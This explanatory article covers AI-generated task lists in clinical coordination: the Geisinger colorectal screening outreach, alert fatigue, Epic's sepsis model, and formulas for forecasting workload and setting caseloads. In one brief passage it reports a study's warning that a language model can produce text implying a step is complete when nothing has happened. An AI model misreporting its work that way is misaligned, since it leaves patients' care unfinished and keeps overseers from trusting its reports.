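# Reviewing AI-generated task lists in clinical coordination: workload, alert fatigue and the quality of human oversight

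## What an AI-generated task list is and what its reviewers are asked to do

An AI-generated task list is a worklist that software compiles from patients' records, usually daily or weekly, for the staff who coordinate their care. Hospitals, clinics and insurers give these lists to nurses, care managers and patient navigators ("coordinators" from here on). Each task pairs a patient with a proposed action, such as calling about an overdue test, arranging a referral or chasing a laboratory result. The coordinator checks the proposal against the patient's record and decides what to do. This check protects patients from the software's mistakes only if coordinators have time for it and actually do it.

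AI-generated task lists are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. The most familiar kind is the alert, a message that interrupts a clinician's work or waits in a queue. Researchers have studied how doctors respond to alerts for decades, but they have hardly studied how coordinators respond to task lists. The direct evidence in this section comes from one colorectal cancer program in which nurses worked through a model's output. The rest comes from related research, mostly on doctors' alerts and on language models in other clinical jobs.

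### From record to closed task

Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, started the program in 2019 to reach primary care patients aged 50 to 75 who were overdue for colorectal cancer screening. In an early account, Geisinger (2022) counted 25,610 such patients. *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning*, a later and much fuller study, describes the program in enough detail to follow a single task through it.

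The task starts with an ordinary outpatient blood count that a clinic collected for some other purpose in the past seven days. A model from the company Medial EarlySign calculates a risk score from this count, the patient's age and sex, and any blood counts from the previous three years. Patients who score at least 0.150, the program's threshold, go on the list. In an average week the model produced about 450 scores, and 11 patients reached the threshold.

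A nurse coordinator then opened each listed patient's chart. Coordinators can accept, change, dismiss or postpone a task on any list. The Geisinger nurses dismissed tasks for patients who had died, were receiving chemotherapy or were in hospital, and phoned the others. If the patient agreed, the nurse scheduled a colonoscopy. If not, the nurse changed the task and offered a visit to the patient's own doctor. After three failed attempts to reach a patient, the nurse sent a certified letter.

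Dismissing a task without doing what it proposes is an override, which can be right or wrong. The nurses were plainly right to dismiss tasks for patients who had died. Dismissing tasks for patients in hospital is harder to judge, because a patient may be home two weeks later and still overdue. Unless the coordinator postpones the task and sets a date to review it, that patient returns to the list only if another blood count produces another high score.

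A language model can draft tasks from clinical text without using a score or threshold. Suppose a discharge summary mentions a lung nodule and advises a repeat scan in three months. The model reads the summary and drafts a task, "book chest CT for March", perhaps with a message to the patient attached. The task reads as if a colleague had written it. The coordinator has to find the passage in the summary, check that the draft has the right patient, scan and month, and make sure that nobody has already booked the scan.

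A booking does not close a task. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) argue that many familiar coordination failures, such as referrals that nobody confirms and test results that nobody follows up in time, come from missing tracking and verification, not from missing knowledge. They propose a software layer that records what triggered each task, the data at that moment, the verdict on the proposal and the action, and then monitors the task until it closes. It has run on stored hospital records but not in live care. They also warn that a language model can produce text implying that a step is complete when nothing has happened, and this warning does not depend on a trial.

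At Geisinger, a dashboard that closed tasks when a colonoscopy was scheduled would have made the program look far more successful than one that waited until the colonoscopy was done. Underberger, Boell and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening Using Machine Learning*, reported that the program scheduled colonoscopies for 68.1% of flagged patients. In the later study, which covers July 2019 to December 2022, 16.0% of flagged cases had a colonoscopy within six months. The gap between these figures is not a no-show rate, because the samples differ, the pandemic intervened and some patients may have gone to other health systems.

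### What the colorectal outreach achieved

Geisinger did not assign patients to the outreach at random. The model flagged older people at higher risk, and 12.1% of them died within two years, compared with 7.9% of the patients it did not flag, so a plain comparison would make the program look harmful. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which assumes that patients with scores of 0.149 and 0.151 differ very little, except that a nurse calls only the patient with 0.151. A jump in outcomes at the threshold then estimates the effect of the outreach, but only for patients near the threshold.

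The rate of colonoscopy within three months rose by 6.0 percentage points at the threshold, from 2.8% just below it. The rate of death from any cause within two years fell by 6.2 points, from 14.3% just below the threshold, a relative reduction of 43%.

The colonoscopy result is plausible, but the estimated effect on mortality seems too large. Six months after scoring, the program had added about 7 colonoscopies per 100 patients near the threshold. Among all flagged patients who had a colonoscopy, 6.4% had colorectal cancer, so 7 extra procedures would find less than half a cancer on average, yet the estimate implies 6 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The researchers suggest that the program may also have led to earlier diagnosis of other cancers, but they lacked the data to show this.

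The nurses' chart review creates a second difficulty. The researchers left out flagged patients whom the nurses did not contact after the review because the patients had died, were in hospital or were on chemotherapy. No nurse reviewed the charts of patients below the threshold, and the article describes no similar exclusion for them. The group above the threshold may therefore be missing some of its sickest patients, while the group below still includes them. This imbalance would also lead to fewer cancer clinic visits above the threshold, and the researchers found about one fewer visit in two years, at the edge of statistical significance. They checked that the two groups matched on age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance, but none of these measures how ill a patient is. How much of the fall in deaths this imbalance explains depends on how many patients were left out after the review.

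Carri Chan of Columbia Business School reported the figure differently in a MedCity News opinion piece, *AI Can Expand Access to Healthcare*, writing that colorectal cancer deaths fell by 43%. The study had no data on causes of death, so it cannot support that claim.

### Doing the work and checking the machine

A coordinator with a task list has to do the work itself, which includes calling, booking, persuading and chasing, and also judge whether the software has proposed the right thing for the right patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a "task layer", where people use an AI system to get something done, and an "oversight layer", where people monitor the system and step in. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist reads scans with the help of AI flags and a senior radiologist audits the decisions, whereas a coordinator who works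 alone from a list has to do both jobs.

Both jobs have to be done in the same working time, but managers can easily count only the calls made and tasks closed. Checking is harder to see because a task accepted after four minutes in the chart and one accepted unread can produce the same log entry. Here, a task counts as assessed only if someone compared it with the record. The nurses interviewed for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* said that reading through a language model's answers, correcting them and filling in what was missing took additional time and effort. They were supervising patients' use of the model, which is related to list review but not the same job.

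Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight never arises by accident: an organisation has to assign it to named people and train them. Those people also need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to do something about it. Where they carry the responsibility without the means, the result is an illusion of human control. Coordinators who may dismiss any task but have no time to open the record are in just that position. (The Geisinger nurses were not. The program allotted 16 hours a week for about 11 flagged patients, or some 85 minutes each, which is one reason to be careful about applying its results to a list of sixty tasks a day.)

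### Wrong tasks and missing tasks

Careful review can catch a task that proposes something the patient does not need or should not have, but it cannot catch a needed task missing from the list, because reviewers have nothing on the screen to check.

The usual measure of wrong tasks is the positive predictive value, the share of listed tasks that were needed. This value depends on how "needed" is defined, even when the definition isn't stated. If it means that the colonoscopy found cancer, the value at Geisinger was 6.4%, counting only patients who had the procedure. But everyone on the list was overdue under the national screening guideline, so nearly every call was needed if the word means that the patient was due for screening.

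Sensitivity is the proportion of patients needing a task who reach the list. At the Geisinger threshold it was 27.7%, so about 72 of every 100 scored patients with colorectal cancer stayed off the list. Patients without a recent outpatient blood count received no score. The nurses could have reviewed their 11 charts a week without error and still not found any of these patients. The health system had set the threshold partly according to the capacity of its nurses and endoscopy unit, so the number of missed patients depended partly on staffing decisions.

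Drafted lists also have gaps when the model skips a line in a discharge summary or never receives the summary. Finding the missing tasks requires a separate check from reviewing the list. Someone has to sample patients who were not on it, or work back from later diagnoses and missed appointments to see whether the software had proposed anything. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to the people who monitor a system's aggregate results over weeks, rather than to the person who handles individual outputs.

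### Lists from risk scores and lists from language models

When a condition is rare, most patients flagged by even a good model will not have it. The Geisinger model flagged only 2.5% of patients without cancer, yet about 15 in 16 colonoscopies among flagged patients found no cancer. Coordinators who work through such a list learn from experience that most flagged patients do not have the condition, and the danger is that they will dismiss one who does.

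Most tasks on a list drafted by a language model may be right, and the danger is that coordinators accept a wrong one. No study in this section measured the accuracy of such a list for coordinators, but two studied something similar. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a model built into the records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters and judged the model's guidance to be in line with local guidelines in 99% of them. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), of which 67 ended up in the final notes. The reviewers rated harm separately from fit with guidelines, so both figures can be true, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 99%. The tool also fully mitigated a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters.

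The error rate was higher in German nursing homes, where *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* tested a language model that sorted nursing notes under clinical indicators. Experts rejected 35 of its 219 suggestions, about one in six. Agreement varied by subject, with experts fully agreeing with 84% of suggestions on mobility and daily life but only 69% of those on medical history. Each suggestion came with the supporting passage from the notes, so the experts could check it.

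Override and acceptance rates have to be interpreted differently for the two kinds of list. An override rate of 90% might be appropriate for a list based on risk scores, but on a drafted list it would mean that the software was broken. A good drafted list should have an acceptance rate of 98%, but the rate will be just as high if the coordinator has stopped reading the drafts. Some systems may select patients by score and then draft the messages, so their coordinators have to check both whether the patient belongs on the list and whether the text is true.

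### What alert fatigue means

Alert fatigue is reduced attention to alerts, including the important ones, after a person has received too many or too many irrelevant ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, set out two explanations for it. Under cognitive overload, people have more information to sort than their time or attention allows. Desensitization is a matter of repetition: the same alert comes round again and again, and the response to it fades. The explanations can both be true, but they call for different remedies. Overload is a reason to remove uninformative alerts or lighten the work, and desensitization is a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look. (In the researchers' own test, on primary care records, overload came out better.)

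Doctors' own accounts are more varied than either explanation suggests. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some had stopped noticing certain alerts, and some recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading the rest. Others read the alerts and found the effort tiring. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue is a matter of degree. Several doctors did not feel fatigued by the alerts they cleared at a glance, and a few quick dismissals had been useful because the alert had prompted a moment's thought.

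Alert fatigue is loosely defined, which makes it hard to measure, and mostly nobody has measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians for an operational definition, meaning a stated rule for deciding when fatigue is present. Only one review had one, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve of the 22 reported how many alerts fired and ten reported override rates. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, although inappropriate overrides are the ones that harm patients. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

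Ray and colleagues also explain why the override rate is a poor substitute. In an earlier study of outpatient prescribing, drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. If fatigue had been the cause, they reason, clinicians would have overridden every type of alert at much the same rate. The prescribers may instead have misjudged how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have presented them badly. In that case, cutting the number of alerts could leave the harmful overrides in place and remove some warnings that patients needed.

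## Forecasting how many tasks the system will generate

A manager can estimate the length of a risk-score list before any coordinator works from it, using four numbers: how many patients the model scores, what share of them need the task that day, and the model's sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without a need who stay off the list. Patients with and without a need have overlapping scores, so raising the threshold shortens the list by removing some patients of both kinds, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

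### The formulas and a worked example

Let N be the number of patients and p the share who need the task.

Tasks per day = N × p × sensitivity + N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Positive predictive value = N × p × sensitivity ÷ tasks per day

Number needed to evaluate = 1 ÷ positive predictive value

In the first formula, the term before the plus sign is the number of needed tasks, and the term after it is the number of unneeded ones. The number needed to evaluate is how many tasks a coordinator reviews for each needed task they find.

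Suppose six coordinators share 2,400 patients, and 2% of the patients need a call on a given day. Then 48 patients need a call and 2,352 do not. The table shows the list at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Needed tasks listed | 38.4 | 28.8 |
| Unneeded tasks listed | 235.2 | 70.6 |
| Tasks per day | 273.6 | 99.4 |
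| Tasks per coordinator | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Needed contacts not listed | 9.6 | 19.2 |

The higher threshold cuts each coordinator's list from about 46 tasks to 17 and doubles the share that are needed, but it leaves about ten more patients a day who need contact off every list. Coordinators avoid about 165 unneeded reviews a day, or about 17 for each needed contact lost. Whether the higher threshold is better depends partly on what the contact is for. A reminder about an overdue eye test can wait for next week's list, but a call to someone who is getting more breathless after leaving hospital may be urgent. It also depends on whether coordinators with 46 tasks each have enough time per task to pick out the 38 patients who need contact from the 235 who don't.

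When need is rare, specificity largely determines the length of the list. In this example, a one-point change in specificity changes the list by about 24 tasks a day, compared with half a task for sensitivity. If a vendor rounds specificity to the nearest whole number, the forecast can therefore be off by up to about 12 tasks a day, which could take up a good part of someone's working day. At 90% specificity, even a model that caught all 48 patients would have a positive predictive value of only 17%. At Geisinger, the model flagged only 2.5% of patients without cancer, but they still made up nearly all of the weekly list.

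The length of the list is also a poor guide to how many patients need contact. If that share doubled from 2% to 4%, the list would grow only from 274 tasks to 307, although it would contain twice as many needed tasks. If the share halved to 1%, the list would shrink to 257. A manager therefore cannot conclude from a steady daily count that patients' needs have not changed.

The formulas count everyone above the threshold on one day. Many of the 235 patients who did not need a call on Monday will have nearly the same score on Tuesday, and unless the software keeps track of which patients a coordinator has dismissed, it will list them again. A forecast should specify whether it counts new tasks or all open ones.

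When a language model drafts the list, the daily number of tasks is the number of new documents multiplied by the average number of tasks the model drafts from each. For example, 80 discharge summaries with an average of 1.5 tasks each produce 120 tasks. That average may change suddenly if the vendor updates the model or somebody rewrites its instructions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Vendors usually supply the figures for sensitivity and specificity, which may not hold in another hospital. The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

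Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on more than 38,000 hospital stays. They measured its area under the curve, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to Epic identifying sepsis cases from billing codes and dating onset from the moment a clinician intervened, so that the model had partly learned to predict what clinicians already knew.

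At a score threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis model alerted on 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh put the positive predictive value at 12%, which means evaluating 8 patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what looks like the same rule, one alert per patient, but the other figures support 8, since the model caught 843 cases among just under 7,000 alerted patients. If staff re-evaluated a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case. Both calculations use the same model and threshold, so a number needed to evaluate means little without the rule for counting alerts and the time allowed for the prediction to come true.

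An alert also adds less when clinicians are already treating the patient, as they were for most of the patients the model identified. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. If an alert counts as needed only when it could have led to earlier treatment, staff would have evaluated nearly 40 patients for each needed alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, pointed out that a score of 6 was within Epic's own recommended range. Raising the threshold would have shortened the list, but the model was already missing two-thirds of the cases at 6 and would have missed more at a higher score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, a later study of the model's second version, cites external tests of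 the first in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can refit to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had refitted it. It did better than the first version on every measure. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Staff would evaluate 4 to 8 alerts for each one followed by sepsis during the hospital stay, and 21 to 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The 2021 results therefore no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded, but more than 100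 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Differences between sites matter more for forecasting than the improvement does. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different list. At 60% sensitivity, specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Using these figures and each site's sepsis rate, the formula gives a list of about 19 of every 100 patients at Michigan and about 5 of every 100 at MetroHealth.

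A better model does not always produce a list with a higher share of needed tasks. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve, 0.92, but its positive predictive value was 20%. Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more than three times as common, had an area under the curve of 0.85 and a positive predictive value of 26%.

The worked example is optimistic by this standard. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its two pairs of sensitivity and specificity fit a single model with an area under the curve of about 0.93. With Michigan's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83%, the same six coordinators would receive 429 tasks a day, of which 7% would be needed.

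### Choosing a threshold with the workload in view

Kaiser Permanente, a health system that owns 21 hospitals in northern California, built its Advance Alert Monitor to warn that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon die or need intensive care. The model recalculates every patient's risk each hour and sends an alert when the risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports both workload and accuracy at this threshold, which produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of those who deteriorate. A ward manager can judge that workload figure far more readily than an area under the curve. Keeping the list this short means that about half of the patients who deteriorate never trigger an alert in time.

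Stanford Hospital accepted a less favorable trade-off for its own deterioration alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the hospital chose a score threshold at which sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. This means that one in five alerts was correct and that four in five deterioration events occurred without an alert. The two hospitals defined deterioration differently, so the figures do not show which model was better.

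Kaiser also changed who saw the alerts. At two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their dashboards. When Kaiser extended the program to the other 19, it hid the scores from ward staff to limit alert fatigue, and specially trained nurses monitored them remotely. When a patient's score reached the threshold, a remote nurse reviewed the chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. Rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients of their own. This moved the first review off the wards, but a nurse still had to open the chart. Kaiser could spread the cost over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many others could do the same.

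The 19 hospitals started using the system at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals already using the system with patients who reached it at hospitals that had not yet started. The second group included patients from the year before the first launch. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group had died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for illness severity, other patient differences and trends over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

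That is a substantial result from nearly 44,000 hospital stays, but the researchers randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the rest of the order for practical reasons. They also looked for changes in vital-sign measurements, treatments and care directives that might explain the lower mortality, and found no clinically significant ones. They could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. They cite an earlier, much smaller randomised trial of deterioration alerts that found shorter stays but no fall in deaths. The Kaiser study is good evidence that a hospital can run a short, screened list at scale, but weaker evidence that the list itself reduced deaths.

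### Why averages hide peaks

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York sends patients symptom questionnaires after surgery and other treatments, and its software alerts the care team when an answer crosses a set limit. The software uses fixed rules, not a learned model, but nurses and office staff work through the alerts in shared inboxes much as coordinators work through a task list. Strachna, Asan and Stetson (2022), in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*, counted 36,838 alerts from 470,841 completed questionnaires between 2016 and early 2021, a rate of 7.8%.

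An even split across the 191 care teams would have given each about 193 alerts over the whole period, but the median inbox received 35. A small number of teams must have received far more than the average, although some of the gap may come from teams that joined late. A manager who planned staffing from the mean would have given most teams too much time and the busiest ones much too little. The number of people sharing an inbox also varied, from 1 to 75.

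The alerts were also uneven over the week. About 54% arrived in business hours, 17% on weekday nights and 29% between Friday evening and Monday morning, when all but one of the programs left the inbox unattended. If the weekday alerts were evenly spread and nobody answered at weekends, staff would have opened 40% of the week's alerts on Monday and 15% on each of the other four days. The real Monday peak was probably lower, because the median response time for weekend alerts was 22 hours, so some staff did answer before Monday. Even so, a team staffed for the daily average would have struggled at the start of the week.

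When managers reviewed the alert rates, they found many alerts for pain on the day after surgery, when pain is normal. They changed the rules so that certain questions would not trigger an alert in the first two or three days. The total number of alerts would not have led them to this change without a breakdown by question and day.

The number of tasks will peak on some days by chance, even when nothing about the patients changes. In the worked example at the higher threshold, each coordinator has 17 tasks on an average day. If tasks arise independently, a given coordinator will have 24 or more on about one day in twenty, and at least one of the six will have that many on about one day in four. Real tasks tend to cluster more than this, because clinics send results in batches and hospitals discharge many patients before a holiday. Timing within the day also matters. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response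 thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, a study of the early warning score used in British hospitals, identifies several alerts in rapid succession as a particular difficulty.

### Running the system silently before launch

In a silent run, the model scores live patients and stores its list every day, but nobody sees the list. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes this stage for an intensive care model, to measure its accuracy on new patients, check for data delays and refine the threshold before any alert goes live. Replaying old records is quicker but can make the system look better than it is, because a blood result timestamped eight o'clock may not have reached the software until eleven, too late for that morning's list.

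A hospital that stores every patient's score, not only the tasks, can later count how long the list would have been at any threshold. It should break the count down by coordinator, weekday and hour, and separate new patients from those already listed the day before. The run needs to include several Mondays and preferably a public holiday.

The count alone does not show how many tasks were needed. Experienced coordinators have to review a sample of listed patients' records to estimate the proportion who need contact (the positive predictive value). They also have to review a sample of unlisted patients' records to estimate how many patients who need contact the threshold misses. The second sample must be much larger because few unlisted patients need contact. At the higher threshold in the worked example, about 19 of the 2,301 unlisted patients do. Reviewing 100 of their records would find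 fewer than one such patient on average, and finding ten would take about 1,200 records.

Accuracy is also much easier to measure before launch than after. Researchers often define sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and cultures. An alert may prompt a clinician to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for Epic's second version. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

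The forecast should include the work that each accepted task creates. Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia developed software to search the past year's brain and nerve scans for possible neurological conditions so they could bring the patients back. The software found many possible cases, but the team was too small to handle them, Jefferson's chief digital officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Stanford Health Care tries to estimate this work in advance. For example, before adopting software that reads heart ultrasounds, it would estimate how many more cardiologists the findings would require.

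Even a careful silent run describes only the months in which it took place. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed the first Epic model through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using the same threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, so a forecast based on those weeks would have seemed reliable, but three weeks after the first cases the share was 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before the first cases. The remaining patients were sicker, however, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Most of the larger hospitals saw a rise, while the change varied among the smaller ones. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported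 getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

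## Setting caseloads from the time a proper review takes

To turn a forecast of tasks into a staffing plan, a manager needs to know how long each review takes. Review time is the time a coordinator needs to open the record, check the task against it and decide. It excludes any phone call or booking that follows, which needs to be scheduled separately. Once the manager has measured review time, they can work out how many tasks one coordinator can assess in a day, and then what caseload (the number of patients one coordinator is responsible for) will produce that many tasks.

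### Timing a review

Observers need a written list of steps before they start, or they will time different things. For most tasks, the coordinator has to:

1. Open the record and confirm that the task names the right patient.
2. Find what triggered the task, such as a laboratory result or a sentence in a discharge summary.
3. Look for reasons not to act, such as a hospital stay or an earlier refusal.
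4. Check whether a colleague has already done or booked what the task proposes.
5. Accept, change, postpone or dismiss the task.
6. Record the decision and, where the rules require it, the reason.

Seiler, Biundo and colleagues (2021), in *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, timed similar work in clinics for patients with pacemakers, defibrillators and implanted heart monitors. The devices send data from the patient's home, and clinic staff review each transmission and decide whether anyone needs to act. An observer with a stopwatch spent a working week in each of 11 clinics in the United States and Europe. Staff often did not do the steps of a review in sequence, so the observer timed each step separately. The researchers identified 17 steps, weighted the time for each by how often it occurred, and added the results. The total averaged between 9.4 and 13.5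 minutes per transmission, depending on the device and the region. A pacemaker transmission differs from a task on a coordinator's list, so the study's method is more applicable to task lists than its specific times are.

Transmissions that needed clinical follow-up took 16 to 22 minutes and the rest took 6 to 11, so a clinic's average depends on the share that need follow-up. Seiler and colleagues assumed a share of 27%, based on an earlier study. When they lowered it to 8%, the average for European pacemaker patients fell from 9.4 minutes to 7.7.

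The sample of tasks used to measure review time should include easy and hard tasks in the same proportions as the full list, and the results should give the spread of times as well as the average. Suppose that 18 of 20 tasks take 3 minutes each and the other two take 23. The full set takes 100 minutes, an average of 5 per task, but a manager who planned with the typical time of 3 minutes would allow only 60. Coordinators would then run out of time on the two hard tasks, which are probably the ones that most need a careful look.

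Reviewers also have to document their checks. The times in Seiler and colleagues' study include logging in, writing up the review, scheduling follow-up and sending information for billing. Three American clinics with software that handled all the manufacturers' devices in one place averaged 11.5 minutes per transmission, compared with 13.6 in three clinics without it, and most of the difference was in time spent on documentation. Medtronic makes the software and employs some of the researchers, and with only six clinics, other differences between them could explain the result. Still, saving two minutes on every review without checking any less would be a large gain.

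Observers should time accepted and dismissed tasks separately. In the opinion piece *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) complains that clinicians must confirm what the software flagged and record whether they agree, even when the clinical picture is already clear. Modi adds that in some organisations clinicians feel they have to explain more when they ignore the software than when they follow it. If accepting a task takes one click and dismissing it takes a typed paragraph, a coordinator short of time has a reason to accept it.

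Logs from the record system are a cheaper way to time reviews. *Higher electronic health record burden among women physicians in academic ambulatory medicine* took a set of measures from Epic's software, including the seconds a physician needs to complete a message after opening it and the days before the sender gets an answer. Logs can cover every coordinator for months, but interruptions distort the times they record. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* counted a median of 107 switches a day between patients' records, among clinicians with a median of 7 patients.

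More seriously, logs measure how fast people work, which may already be too fast for a proper check. To find out how long a review should take, a manager can ask experienced coordinators to work through a sample of tasks without a time limit, have a colleague verify their decisions, and compare their times with the logs.

Text drafted by a language model can take a surprising amount of time to review. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care physicians edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% as much physician time as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier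 simulated study.

It also took slightly longer than reviewing notes by human clinicians, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, physicians described the editing as mentally demanding. Independent raters judged that the edits improved diagnostic quality in about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in 22%. The researchers, all Google employees, say they had not trained the physicians for this work. A one-line task is much quicker to check than a consultation, but a manager should not assume that checking a draft takes a small fraction of the time needed to write it.

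### From minutes to patients

In the running example, six coordinators share 2,400 patients, or 400 each. Suppose each coordinator has 120 minutes a day for review and a proper review takes 5 minutes on average. Each coordinator can then properly review 24 tasks a day.

At the lower threshold, each coordinator receives about 46 tasks, which take 228 minutes to review properly. If coordinators try to finish the list in 120 minutes, they have 2.6 minutes per task, about half the time a proper review takes. At the higher threshold, each coordinator receives about 17 tasks, which take 83 minutes and leave 37 minutes to spare.

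To convert the limit into a caseload, divide the tasks a coordinator can assess by the tasks each patient generates:

Patients per coordinator = (review minutes per day ÷ minutes per review) ÷ tasks per patient per day

The lower threshold produces 0.114 tasks per patient per day, so a coordinator who reviews 24 tasks a day can cover about 210 patients. At that caseload, the team would need 12 coordinators instead of six. The higher threshold produces 0.0414 tasks per patient per day, which allows each coordinator to cover about 580 patients.

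The average review time per task may change with the threshold, because a longer list contains a larger share of unneeded tasks and these may be quicker to dismiss. Suppose that a needed task takes 8.7 minutes and an unneeded one 3.5, a ratio close to that in most of the European device clinics. The average at the higher threshold is still 5 minutes, but at the lower threshold it drops to 4.2, and the 46 tasks take 193 minutes instead of 228. The list is still far too long, but the difference would matter in a closer case. A review time measured at one threshold therefore needs checking before anyone uses it at another.

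### Absences, Mondays and backlogs

A caseload of 580 leaves no spare time, so it works only if every coordinator comes in every day and the number of tasks is the same each day. If each of six coordinators is away on one working day in ten, for holidays, illness or training, at least one will be absent on 47% of days.

With the actual caseload of 400 at the higher threshold, the team can absorb one absence. The other five share 99 tasks, about 20 each, and each need 99 minutes. If Monday brings 50% more tasks than an average day and all six are present, each has 25 tasks and needs 124 minutes, just over the limit. If one is away, the remaining five have 30 tasks each and need 149 minutes each. They can either assess 120 tasks properly and leave 29 for Tuesday, or cut each review to 4 minutes.

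The table shows the largest caseload a team of six can manage under different conditions, assuming the same Monday peak and 5 minutes per review.

| What the team must withstand | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An average day with everyone present | 210 | 580 |
| One absence on an average day | 175 | 483 |
| A Monday with everyone present | 140 | 386 |
| A Monday with one absence | 117 | 322 |

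A manager who wants every task assessed on the day it appears would have to set the caseload at about 320, little more than half the theoretical limit. The caseload can be higher if some tasks can safely wait until Tuesday, but the manager would need to know which tasks are urgent to make that choice sensibly.

The calculation allows the same review time for a colleague's patients as for one's own, which is optimistic. *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* (Castonguay, Paré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 home care nurses who followed heart failure patients through connected scales, watches and other devices. One nurse found it overwhelming to cover for colleagues and receive alerts about unfamiliar patients, and admitted, "I just did the bare minimum." Nurses said they needed to know a patient to interpret the readings.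 Each had only one to five patients on the system, so covering became hard even with small numbers, though they also had other patients. The program did not track alert volumes or response times, so the interviews don't show how many extra minutes to allow for an unfamiliar patient. A timing study could measure this if it sampled reviews by covering staff separately.

Backlogs also develop when nobody is away, because the number of tasks varies by chance. A coordinator who finishes early on Tuesday cannot use the spare time to review Wednesday's tasks, but any tasks left over from a busy Tuesday are added to Wednesday's. The closer the average workload is to the limit, the less spare time coordinators have to clear the backlog.

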